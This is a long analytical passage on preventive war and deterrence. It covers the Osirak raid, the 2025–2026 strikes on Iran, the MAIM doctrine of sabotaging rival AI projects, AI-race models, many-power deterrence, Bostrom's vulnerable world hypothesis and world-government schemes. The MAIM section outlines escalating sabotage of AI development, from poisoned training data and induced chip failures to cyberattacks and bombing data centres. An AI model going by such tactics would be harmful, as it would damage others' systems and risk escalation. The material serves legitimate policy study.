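Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and lost no aircraft. The attack removed one route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein's government then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack had turned an unfocused effort into a determined one. Foreign intelligence services missed most of the new programme, which inspectors found and dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War.

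In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its leaders suspected that Saddam had revived his nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that he had ended it in 1991. Saddam did not do everything he could to dispel the suspicion, because he did not want to look weak to Iran, which he had fought for eight years. Debs and Monteiro treat the invasion as the kind of war their theory predicts, in which one side cannot see what the other is building. The war was far more expensive and deadly than the raid of 1981. It killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

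Iran had let outsiders see much more. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily before June 2025. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons.

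Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. They hit the main enrichment sites and may have delayed a bomb by years, but they also ended most inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, then allowed visits to undamaged sites under an agreement made in Cairo that September. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month.

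American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. The next day, the IAEA told its members that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes American strikes and Iranian drone attacks continuing in mid-November.

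By then nobody outside Iran could say for certain where the enriched uranium was. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began. After the second war started, the only site they managed to visit was the Bushehr power station, in September 2026. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

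Iran says it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it. It has accused the Americans and Israelis of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes, and it objected when the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. This is an example of a commitment problem. Inspections could reassure the Americans that Iran is not building a bomb, but they could also reveal targets for American strikes, and Iran has no reason to trust a promise not to use the information that way. Such a promise is even harder to believe because Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after he gave up Libya's programme.

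As of late 2026 there is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, so the attacks may still prevent one. But two wars against a much weaker state without nuclear weapons have not assured the United States that Iran is staying unarmed. In the example above, a ruler attacks when it puts the chance of a secret programme above one in three. An attack that drives out the inspectors can raise that estimate and bring the ruler closer to attacking again.

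### Sabotaging a bid for dominance in AI

Rivals can apply the same reasoning to a would-be ruler. If a project seemed about to give one state a decisive advantage, rival states could attack the project while they were still able to. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

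The chief worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper distinguishes two degrees of dominance that such AI might give its owner. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals in most disputes while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome those deterrents too, and would come close to making its owner a singleton. Rivals would also be in danger if the owner lost control of the AI, so they have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

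They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Their example is a single AI that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

A rival could respond in steps. It would begin with espionage and then secretly degrade the AI model's training, for instance by tampering with the data or making chips fail more often. The precedent for such sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. If secret sabotage didn't work, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, and after that bomb the data centres. The most extreme step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

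Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project. Data centres above ground cannot be defended from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one might take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction or recruit someone who worked there. They therefore recommend leaving the projects vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections, so that rivals don't bomb data centres that only run chatbots.

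Under MAIM, rivals strike a state that is about to gain a monopoly, whereas Russell in 1945 wanted the state that already had one to strike rivals who might catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is less reassuring now than when they made it in September 2025, before the second war.

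### Objections to MAIM

Detection is the most basic difficulty, because a state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it learns of it in time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that incoming missiles are hard to miss, while developers might spread AI training across many sites or put it underground. Even if a data centre is visible, observers can't tell from seeing it how capable its models are. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes.

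*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage can fill much of the gap, since an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a spy into most companies. That may be true of ordinary companies, but a government that expected sabotage would presumably improve their security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow acceptable range, in which the projects are secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage.

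Critics also ask where the red line would be. AI research speeds up gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event, so the leading state could advance by the same salami-slicing that a ruler might use on the province. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threshold. This reply is partly right, but a cyberattack that took down the power grid would be obvious, whereas a rival might not notice when AI research had crossed the line.

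Even a clear line could be useless if rivals have too little time to respond once it is crossed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one critic thinks a recursion might finish in days or weeks, while most projections allow months or years. If progress became ten times faster, a rival that took three months to notice and respond would face 30 months' worth of advances at the old pace. A government that learns of a data centre still under construction has much longer to respond. For this reason, MIRI's essay favours drawing the line earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in one place.

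Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI, and developers who discover corrupted training can go back to an earlier saved version. In the two series of war games that the essay draws on, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is still useful, because a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and doing so would reveal its intentions.

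The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China attacked American data centres, it would risk the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the danger would grow as projects became harder to hack, because bombardment would be the only threat left.

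Under the critical-risk formula, the risk of nuclear war that China should accept to stop an American project depends heavily on what China believes. Suppose American domination would be a loss of 40 to China, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. If China were certain that the project would lead to domination, it should accept up to a 40 per cent risk of nuclear war to stop it. If it thought domination only 25 per cent likely, its expected loss from doing nothing would be 10, and it should accept no more than a 10 per cent risk. Chinese leaders who doubted that superintelligence was close would accept very little risk.

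Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates the danger of escalation, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses would at least make each side's moves easier to interpret. They may be right that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, but a doctrine that encourages states to prepare for sabotage could also make them quicker to use it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply that a leader in AI should neither ignore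 the threat of sabotage nor count on its rivals to carry it out.

Delaney also sees a commitment problem for the leader. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had such an advantage, no outside pressure could make it keep the promise. He suggests that the United States might build the restriction into the AI, along with an instruction to block any attempt to make a version without the restriction. He doubts that the Americans would want to limit themselves so strictly. China would also need some way to check that the restriction was real.

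Other strategists would rather make the race less frightening. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also stress resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

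### A race in which waiting offers no safety

Mutual assured destruction restrains both sides because a state that does not attack can expect to survive. In Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence, first circulated in December 2025, a state has no such assurance. The winner dominates the loser, who has no second strike, and a badly made system would ruin both.

Tan compares the two situations by asking how valuable the prize must be before a state acts first. Let I be the cost of acting and D the cost of disaster. In the nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and the prize must be worth at least:

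**(I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

In the AI race, π is the chance that the new system is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize. The threshold is:

**I / ((1 − 2S) × π)**

The shared disaster D cancels out of the formula for the AI race. Suppose that I is 10, D is 1,000, π is 90 per cent and the loser gets nothing. A nuclear first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 122, while a state in the AI race would go ahead for any prize above 11. If D doubled, the nuclear threshold would rise to 233 and the AI threshold would stay at 11.

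If the AI is worth 50, going first has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10, or −65. Letting the rival go first is worth −100. Each side therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region".

The −100 depends on the assumption that a rival will launch an equally dangerous system as soon as the other side holds back. If the rival might also wait, or might use the time to make its system safer, waiting has some value. Tan's players also have no way to attack each other's projects. MAIM would give them one, so a state that fell behind could sabotage the leader's project instead of rushing out an unsafe system of its own.

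One remedy Tan considers within the model is reliable monitoring. It would calm the early part of the race, because each side could see that the other was years from success. Near the end it could do the opposite, because a state that saw its rival about to win might launch whatever it had. Another remedy is sharing the prize, which would remove the reason to hurry. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent before neither side would launch earlier than was best for the two together. But a winner that dominated everyone else would have no reason to hand over almost half of its gains, so this remedy has the same commitment problem as the ruler's promise to an unarmed province.

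The model also assumes that superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons. If a few of its submarines survived, the loser could still retaliate and would have much less to fear from coming second. The nuclear powers are unlikely to agree on how safe they would be. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A would-be ruler could therefore reach an understanding with China and still be attacked by Russia.

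## What changes with many holders

A ruler that faces both China and Russia has to avoid provoking either of them, and every further holder adds another chance that somebody will fire. Suppose a ruler makes the same demand of n holders. Each retaliates with probability p, and no holder's decision affects any other's. The chance that at least one retaliates is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If p is 1 per cent, the danger grows like this:

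| Number of holders | Average number that retaliate | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 18 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

The ruler's gains may also grow. Suppose a tax is worth 20 from each province and a retaliatory strike does 1,000 in damage. If each province has a 1 per cent chance of striking, the ruler expects to lose 10 for every 20 it collects, whether it taxes one province or a hundred. The number of provinces therefore doesn't affect whether V > p × D holds. But a ruler that taxed a hundred provinces would probably lose at least one city. To keep the chance of any strike at 1 per cent, it would have to reduce the risk from each province to about 0.01 per cent.

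Other demands are worth the same to the ruler however many holders have to obey. For example, a worldwide ban on dangerous virus experiments might be worth 50. The expected loss from imposing it is 40 with four holders, so the ruler should go ahead, but with nine holders the expected loss rises to 90 and the ruler should not impose it.

### Holders that watch one another

Real holders would not decide independently. If a hundred provinces all copied the same leader, the chance of any retaliation would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but any retaliation would come from all hundred at once. The average number of strikes would still be one. A ruler that could survive the loss of one city but not of a hundred would therefore be safer if the provinces decided independently.

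Holders could also form a coalition, but in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) doubted that nuclear forces add up the way armies do. He argued that a decision to use the weapons against a third party might be fatal to every member of an alliance, so each will want to keep that decision for itself. Ten provinces might promise to avenge one another, but each would hope that another would fire first. They could more easily agree to withhold their taxes, since nobody has to risk destruction to do that.

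Some holders might help the ruler instead. If one province sold warheads to bandits, the others would be in as much danger as the ruler and might close their ports to the seller or lend troops against it. The seller would still have its weapons, but fewer places to buy fuel and nobody to hide its submarines.

Specialists disagree about whether deterrence works differently with more than two great powers. Astorino (2021) says that the number of equal rivals does not change the theory. Cioffi-Revilla (2024), in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers*, says that no level of armament gives stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances. One possible reason is that a state needs more weapons to survive a joint attack by two rivals than an attack by either one, and each rival may then feel outgunned.

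Both could be right, since the same theory can apply to every pair of states while the pairs interfere with one another. Nine holders make 36 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Acton, in *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes a "trilemma" in which a state that arms against one adversary alarms another. A ruler that built interceptors to stop one small province would likewise alarm all the others. Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, adds that each new participant multiplies the factors that deterrence depends on, many of them unknown.

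### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The table keeps p fixed as the number of holders grows, but Waltz thought the weapons would make each holder more careful. He expected the world to have "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states someday, and he thought that more might be better if they arrived slowly. He has been right about the pace so far, since he counted seven nuclear states in 1981 and there are nine now.

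Waltz argued that states are careless about war when they expect it to do them little harm. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with little information because they expected an easy victory over Russia. Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious in the Cuban missile crisis. Between nuclear states, a large conquest invites retaliation, and a small one isn't worth the risk. A state that can punish an invader also has less need to seize its neighbours' land as a buffer.

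Waltz held in later versions of the argument that a few hidden bombs would be enough to deter even the strongest power, as *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest summarises. He said that if the United States had thought in 1990 that Iraq had some, it would have had to handle the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. If he was right, the spread of nuclear weapons could reduce the number of wars while making it harder for a ruler to stop those that remained. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) quotes the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who feared that "rogue states" would use nuclear blackmail to keep stronger powers from stopping their wars.

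The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Waltz, first published in 1995. He argued that armed forces, rather than leaders, look after the weapons, and that large organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and lose sight of their overall purpose. He did not claim that new nuclear states would have mad or stupid leaders.

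Sagan argued that stable deterrence has three requirements. An existing nuclear state must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Both sides must then build forces that can survive an attack, and neither may use a weapon by accident or without permission. He thought military organisations would tend to fail at all three unless civilians kept firm control. Officers, for instance, are more open than civilians to the idea that war is better now than later, and they leave postwar problems to politicians. Sagan tested his theory mainly on the United States because its armed forces are professional and under strong civilian control, so any failures he found there would probably be worse elsewhere.

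Accidents can happen even when no one wants a war. According to The National Interest, UN inspectors found in the early 1990s that Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that a bomb might have gone off if it fell off a desk. Sagan therefore recommended very small arsenals, with the parts of each weapon stored separately and civilians in charge of the warheads. That would make accidents rarer, but a province that feared its ruler would hesitate to do this, because unassembled bombs in a warehouse are easy to destroy.

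The National Interest's reviewer thought Sagan had conceded too much, since his argument implies that well-managed nuclear forces would keep the peace. The reviewer expected trouble even among competent states, because the side that takes more risks in a confrontation tends to win. If each side believes the other will back down, both will hold firm. The Soviet Union, for example, took a harder line abroad soon after it got the bomb. This is a better objection to Waltz than the danger of accidents alone, because better safety procedures would not solve the problem.

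The historical record is still too short to show how likely a nuclear attack is in any given year. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, points out that a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to more than 50 per cent after 69 years. Waltz mocked such reasoning by recalling that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called it a "statistical fact" that somebody would use the weapons within ten years. Rendall answers that a few decades are too short to tell. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without another nuclear attack would be 44 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The peace so far is evidence for the lower figure, but not strong evidence.

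The difference matters more as the number of holders grows. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of starting a nuclear war by accident, nine holders have a 36 per cent chance of at least one such war in fifty years, and a hundred holders have a 99 per cent chance. This risk exists whether or not a ruler presses its demands, so it does not count towards p. It gives the ruler a reason to disarm the holders, and may give some of them a reason to accept disarmament.

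### Intriligator and Brito's model

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, less confident than Waltz and less alarmed than Sagan, tried to work out which combinations of arsenals prevent war. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare 1990) describes their model. Each side has two thresholds for the damage it would suffer in a war. Above the higher threshold it will not start a war, and below the lower one it still regards war as an option. Between the two thresholds it has no particular wish to attack, but nothing firmly stops it.

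Suppose the thresholds are ten and three cities. If two states can each destroy at least ten of the other's cities, they are in the model's "cone of stable mutual deterrence". If neither can destroy three, each has reason to strike first. If one can destroy fifty and the other only two, the stronger deters the weaker, and peace depends on the stronger state's restraint.

In this scheme, the province falls in the uncertain middle zone if five of its ten warheads would reach their targets. A missile shield that cut that number to two would make war an option for the ruler again, which is why most theorists of this school oppose such shields.

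Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, extended the reasoning to many states. According to Kugler and Zagare, they concluded that a few states with small stockpiles are dangerous because one of them might be tempted to strike first. As more states acquire large stockpiles, the probability of war falls toward zero. But a new nuclear state starts with a small stockpile, so it has to pass through the dangerous region before it reaches the safe one. The superpowers did not reach the safe region until about 1974. Waltz worried less about this passage because he set the threshold for safety very low, at one or two bombs on a capital.

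Kugler and Zagare object that nothing terrible happened during the passage. The Soviet Union did not attack China while the Chinese arsenal was small, despite their bitter rivalry, and the model can at best explain this as luck. A 1986 critique, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, argues that the model's results depend on questionable assumptions about when states attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

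The two economists later became more cautious. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, point out that the total risk depends on how much more careful each state becomes. Suppose nine states each have a 0.2 per cent chance of deliberately starting a nuclear war this year, for a total of about 1.8 per cent. A tenth joins, and everyone becomes more careful. If each state's risk falls to 0.19 per cent, the total rises to about 1.9 per cent. If it falls to 0.15 per cent, the total drops to about 1.5 per cent. No theory of politics is precise enough to distinguish 0.19 from 0.15. They thought accidents probably mattered more than deliberate war anyway, which brings them close to Sagan.

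### Easy nukes

All these writers assume that only a state can build a nuclear weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if building one had been easy. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also discovered a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

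In Bostrom's story, Szilard tries to keep the method for making the bomb secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The American government closes the physics departments, and the expelled students work out the reason. Once the method is public, people destroy cities out of hatred, for revenge, to extort money or to see what would happen. In the more hopeful version, the survivors give up electricity and glass and live under constant surveillance. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor for anyone to build another bomb.

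Bostrom regards it as luck that real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

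The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at a high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which means at least 8,000 in a world of eight billion. If police caught 99.99 per cent of them in time, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. For that chance to fall to 1 per cent, police could miss only about one in 800,000.

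Persuasion would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the danger by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because a future technology might let one person kill either a million people or everybody. If one person could kill everybody, 4,000 attackers would be about as dangerous as 8,000.

The hypothesis is easy to overstate. A weapon that takes a skilled team a year to build and destroys part of one city would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive its invention. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom says nobody believes any non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

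### Weapons without a return address

An extortionist with a bomb wants something, so a ruler can pay him, threaten him or wait for him to lose his nerve. If a person wants only destruction, the ruler has nothing to offer him. In the critical-risk formula, disaster counts as a win for him, so no risk of it will make him yield.

Most armed groups fall somewhere between the two. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leaders had learned that the police were about to raid them and hoped to disrupt the investigation, but the police raided the cult's buildings two days later. Retaliating gave Aum no protection, partly because the government had far more to fear from leaving the cult alone than from raiding it.

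A terrorist group may have no territory to bomb. According to The National Interest, Sagan feared that nuclear weapons from unstable states could reach groups like al-Qaeda, whose bombs would have "no return address". The victim could threaten the state that supplied the weapon only if it could identify that state.

The same inequality applies to an anonymous attacker as to a ruler. Suppose a state would gain 20 by secretly destroying a rival's port and lose 1,000 if the rival identified and punished it. If the chance of punishment is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50, which exceeds the gain. At 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 10 and the attack becomes worthwhile. More holders mean more suspects, and a victim that picked one of nine equally likely suspects to punish would choose an innocent one eight times out of nine.

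However, states have good reason not to count on anonymity. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that investigators trace roughly three-quarters of attacks that kill 100 or more people to the groups responsible. Few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and few of those sponsors have nuclear weapons or the material for them. Tracing an attack to its sponsor would be harder if a hundred states had the bomb, and the prospect of being traced would not deter a person who expects to die.

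Biological attacks are harder to trace. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating one scientist, who later received a settlement of several million dollars. In 2008 it concluded that the attacker was another scientist, who worked at an army biodefence laboratory and killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. It can also be hard to tell whether an outbreak is natural. Five years after covid-19 appeared, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident.

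Anonymity makes biological weapons more suitable for secret attack than for deterrence. If the province revealed its stockpile, the ruler could store medicines or prepare a vaccine. A tested missile loses much less of its effectiveness when an enemy learns of it. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Because it denied that the programme existed, it could hardly use the weapons to bargain.

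Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. The United States suspected this, vaccinated about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax and attacked anyway. Iraq admitted only in 1995 that it had filled the weapons. Its leaders did not use them even while losing the war, perhaps because they feared a nuclear response.

A contagious disease could do far more damage, but it would probably spread to the province itself and to neutral countries. The ruler might therefore doubt that the province's leaders would release it, and the other holders would have good reason to help the ruler stop them. But a small laboratory is much harder to find than a missile silo, so the ruler may be unable to disarm the province and may have little idea whether it is armed. The result would be a weak deterrent and constant suspicion.

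### Policing everyone

If threats cannot stop the worst attackers, somebody has to catch them before they act. Bostrom proposes very effective "preventive policing" inside each state and strong "global governance" between states. He illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He says the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

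States would also need a way to constrain one another, because if one malicious person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom says that one superpower dominant enough to impose the safeguards on all other states in an emergency would in theory be enough, even without a world republic. Such a superpower would effectively be a singleton. He also thinks the system might have to exist before the danger appeared, because the world might have only days to respond once a dangerous method was public.

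Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. Despots could use the cameras to prevent rebellion, people with unpopular opinions would have nowhere to hide, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let another replace it. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued this last point in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have ended after defeat in war, or after their leaders saw how much better freer countries were doing, and a world government would have no other countries to fight or compare itself with.

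David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that growing complexity can itself make civilisation fragile. If everyone's survival depended on a single monitoring system, that system would be very complex, and a fault or a hacker could blind it everywhere at once.

False alarms would also be a problem. Software that identified all 8,000 would-be destroyers but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each guilty one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The people running the surveillance would also have to be monitored. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the killer was a trusted government scientist whose job was to protect people from anthrax.

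Measures that require much less power than a panopticon might be enough for today's dangers. Bostrom suggests vetting staff at some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that individuals don't own the machines that make it. These measures work only while a weapon still needs rare skills or equipment.

A ruler who makes demands of people who would attack anyway hardly raises the risk of an attack. Each of the nine nuclear states can give a ruler good reason to leave it alone, but if thousands of people who cannot be deterred had such weapons, everyone else would have a reason to want a ruler. If those people attacked before a ruler was in place, however, the survivors might have no cities, tax offices or police through which anyone could rule.

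Armed states could still block Bostrom's remedy, because cameras that watch every citizen would also watch the crews of missile trucks. Suppose a ruler believed that leaving one nuclear-armed country unmonitored carried a 50 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. Monitoring would then prevent an expected 5,000 units of harm, and the ruler should insist on it even if a retaliatory strike that did 1,000 units were certain. A government that believed in the same danger might agree to the cameras, but one that thought the ruler had exaggerated the danger to find its warheads would have reason to fight.

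## World government with armed members

Governments might agree to a common authority without fighting over it. The argument that nobody can rule armed actors assumes that ruling ultimately rests on force, but a world government that its members joined freely might need very little force. Whether it could do without force altogether depends on what happens when an armed member stops agreeing.

### From nuclear danger to world government

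The usual case for such a government extends Hobbes's argument for a sovereign from people to states with nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), Kavka calls it the Nuclear World Government Argument and says several writers had recently made it.

The argument works only if nuclear states are as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals. Kavka argues that they are not, because each can deter the others by threatening retaliation, a point Wendt discusses. Even if they were, a world government might not be the only solution. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) considers it alongside other alternatives to deterrence: unilateral disarmament, missile defence, nuclear coercion and mutual disarmament. Showing that the nuclear danger requires a world government also means showing that these alternatives would not reduce it as much.

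Founding a world government would also be difficult. Hobbes's subjects can hand over their swords to a sovereign whose army is stronger than any of them, but a world government whose members kept their warheads would have no such army. During the Cold War, Crisis Magazine's *Case Against World Government* argued that the obstacles to general nuclear disarmament are also obstacles to creating a world government by agreement. A state that keeps its weapons because it distrusts its rivals won't give them to an authority those rivals might control.

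### An international force in a disarmed world

In 1962 the American government proposed a plan that would have left no member armed well enough to resist a United Nations peace force. States would reduce their own forces in stages while the peace force grew, until no country could threaten anyone beyond its borders, according to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965).

Schelling considered the military side of such plans in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963). He thought that a force meant to be more than ceremonial would need a strategy, though he did not expect anyone to find an ideal one, since even the great powers struggled to do so for their familiar military rivalry. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* agrees that the force would need a strategy, and adds that states would argue over it more than over almost anything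 else, because it would do so much to shape world politics.

Suppose inspectors report that a large industrial country has started building warheads. The world government's force could threaten to bomb the country's cities, but it would be threatening millions of people it was founded to protect, most of whom knew nothing about the warheads. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) asked whether a world police authority might end up with a doctrine of massive retaliation that nobody believed. A threat to arrest the leaders would be more believable, but the force would have to get past the country's police to reach them. It could instead occupy the warhead factories, if it had enough troops nearby.

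A national army usually knows its likely enemies and can prepare to fight them. An international force would have to prepare to fight its own members, and planning for this would itself be awkward. International officers planning to occupy factories in Ohio, for example, would probably have American colleagues nearby. Schelling noted that even NATO could not acknowledge or plan for certain contingencies because they were too sensitive.

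The force would also need bases. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to keep them out of the twelve most populous countries and put the main ones on islands or peninsulas that were easy to defend. Sohn's suggestions included Iceland, Malta and Trinidad. Schelling proposed stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* finds this far more practical, and calls it odd to worry about the safety of a force that is supposed to be stronger than everyone else. Troops in Ohio could reach a factory there within hours, without having to cross an ocean from Iceland, but they would be surrounded by the people they were trying to police.

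A country could resist the world government's force without firing a shot, for example by refusing to sell it fuel and spare parts. The force would therefore need its own supplies, and perhaps its own industry. Its soldiers might also refuse to fight their own countrymen. Some planners took the French Foreign Legion as a model for a multinational army. But in April 1961 one of the Legion's parachute regiments took a leading part in a revolt by French generals in Algiers, and the French government then disbanded the regiment.

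Soldiers who obeyed their commander too readily would be dangerous if he wanted to rule the world himself. Sohn proposed entrusting command to a committee of five or seven people, preferably from small countries. Schelling mentioned that a distrustful political authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

Despite these problems, the force would start from a much better position than a ruler facing armed provinces. In the inequality V > p × D, the damage D from a country with no warheads is fairly small, so the force could enforce many demands. It would keep this advantage only as long as it could stop members before their first warheads were ready.

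### The race to rearm

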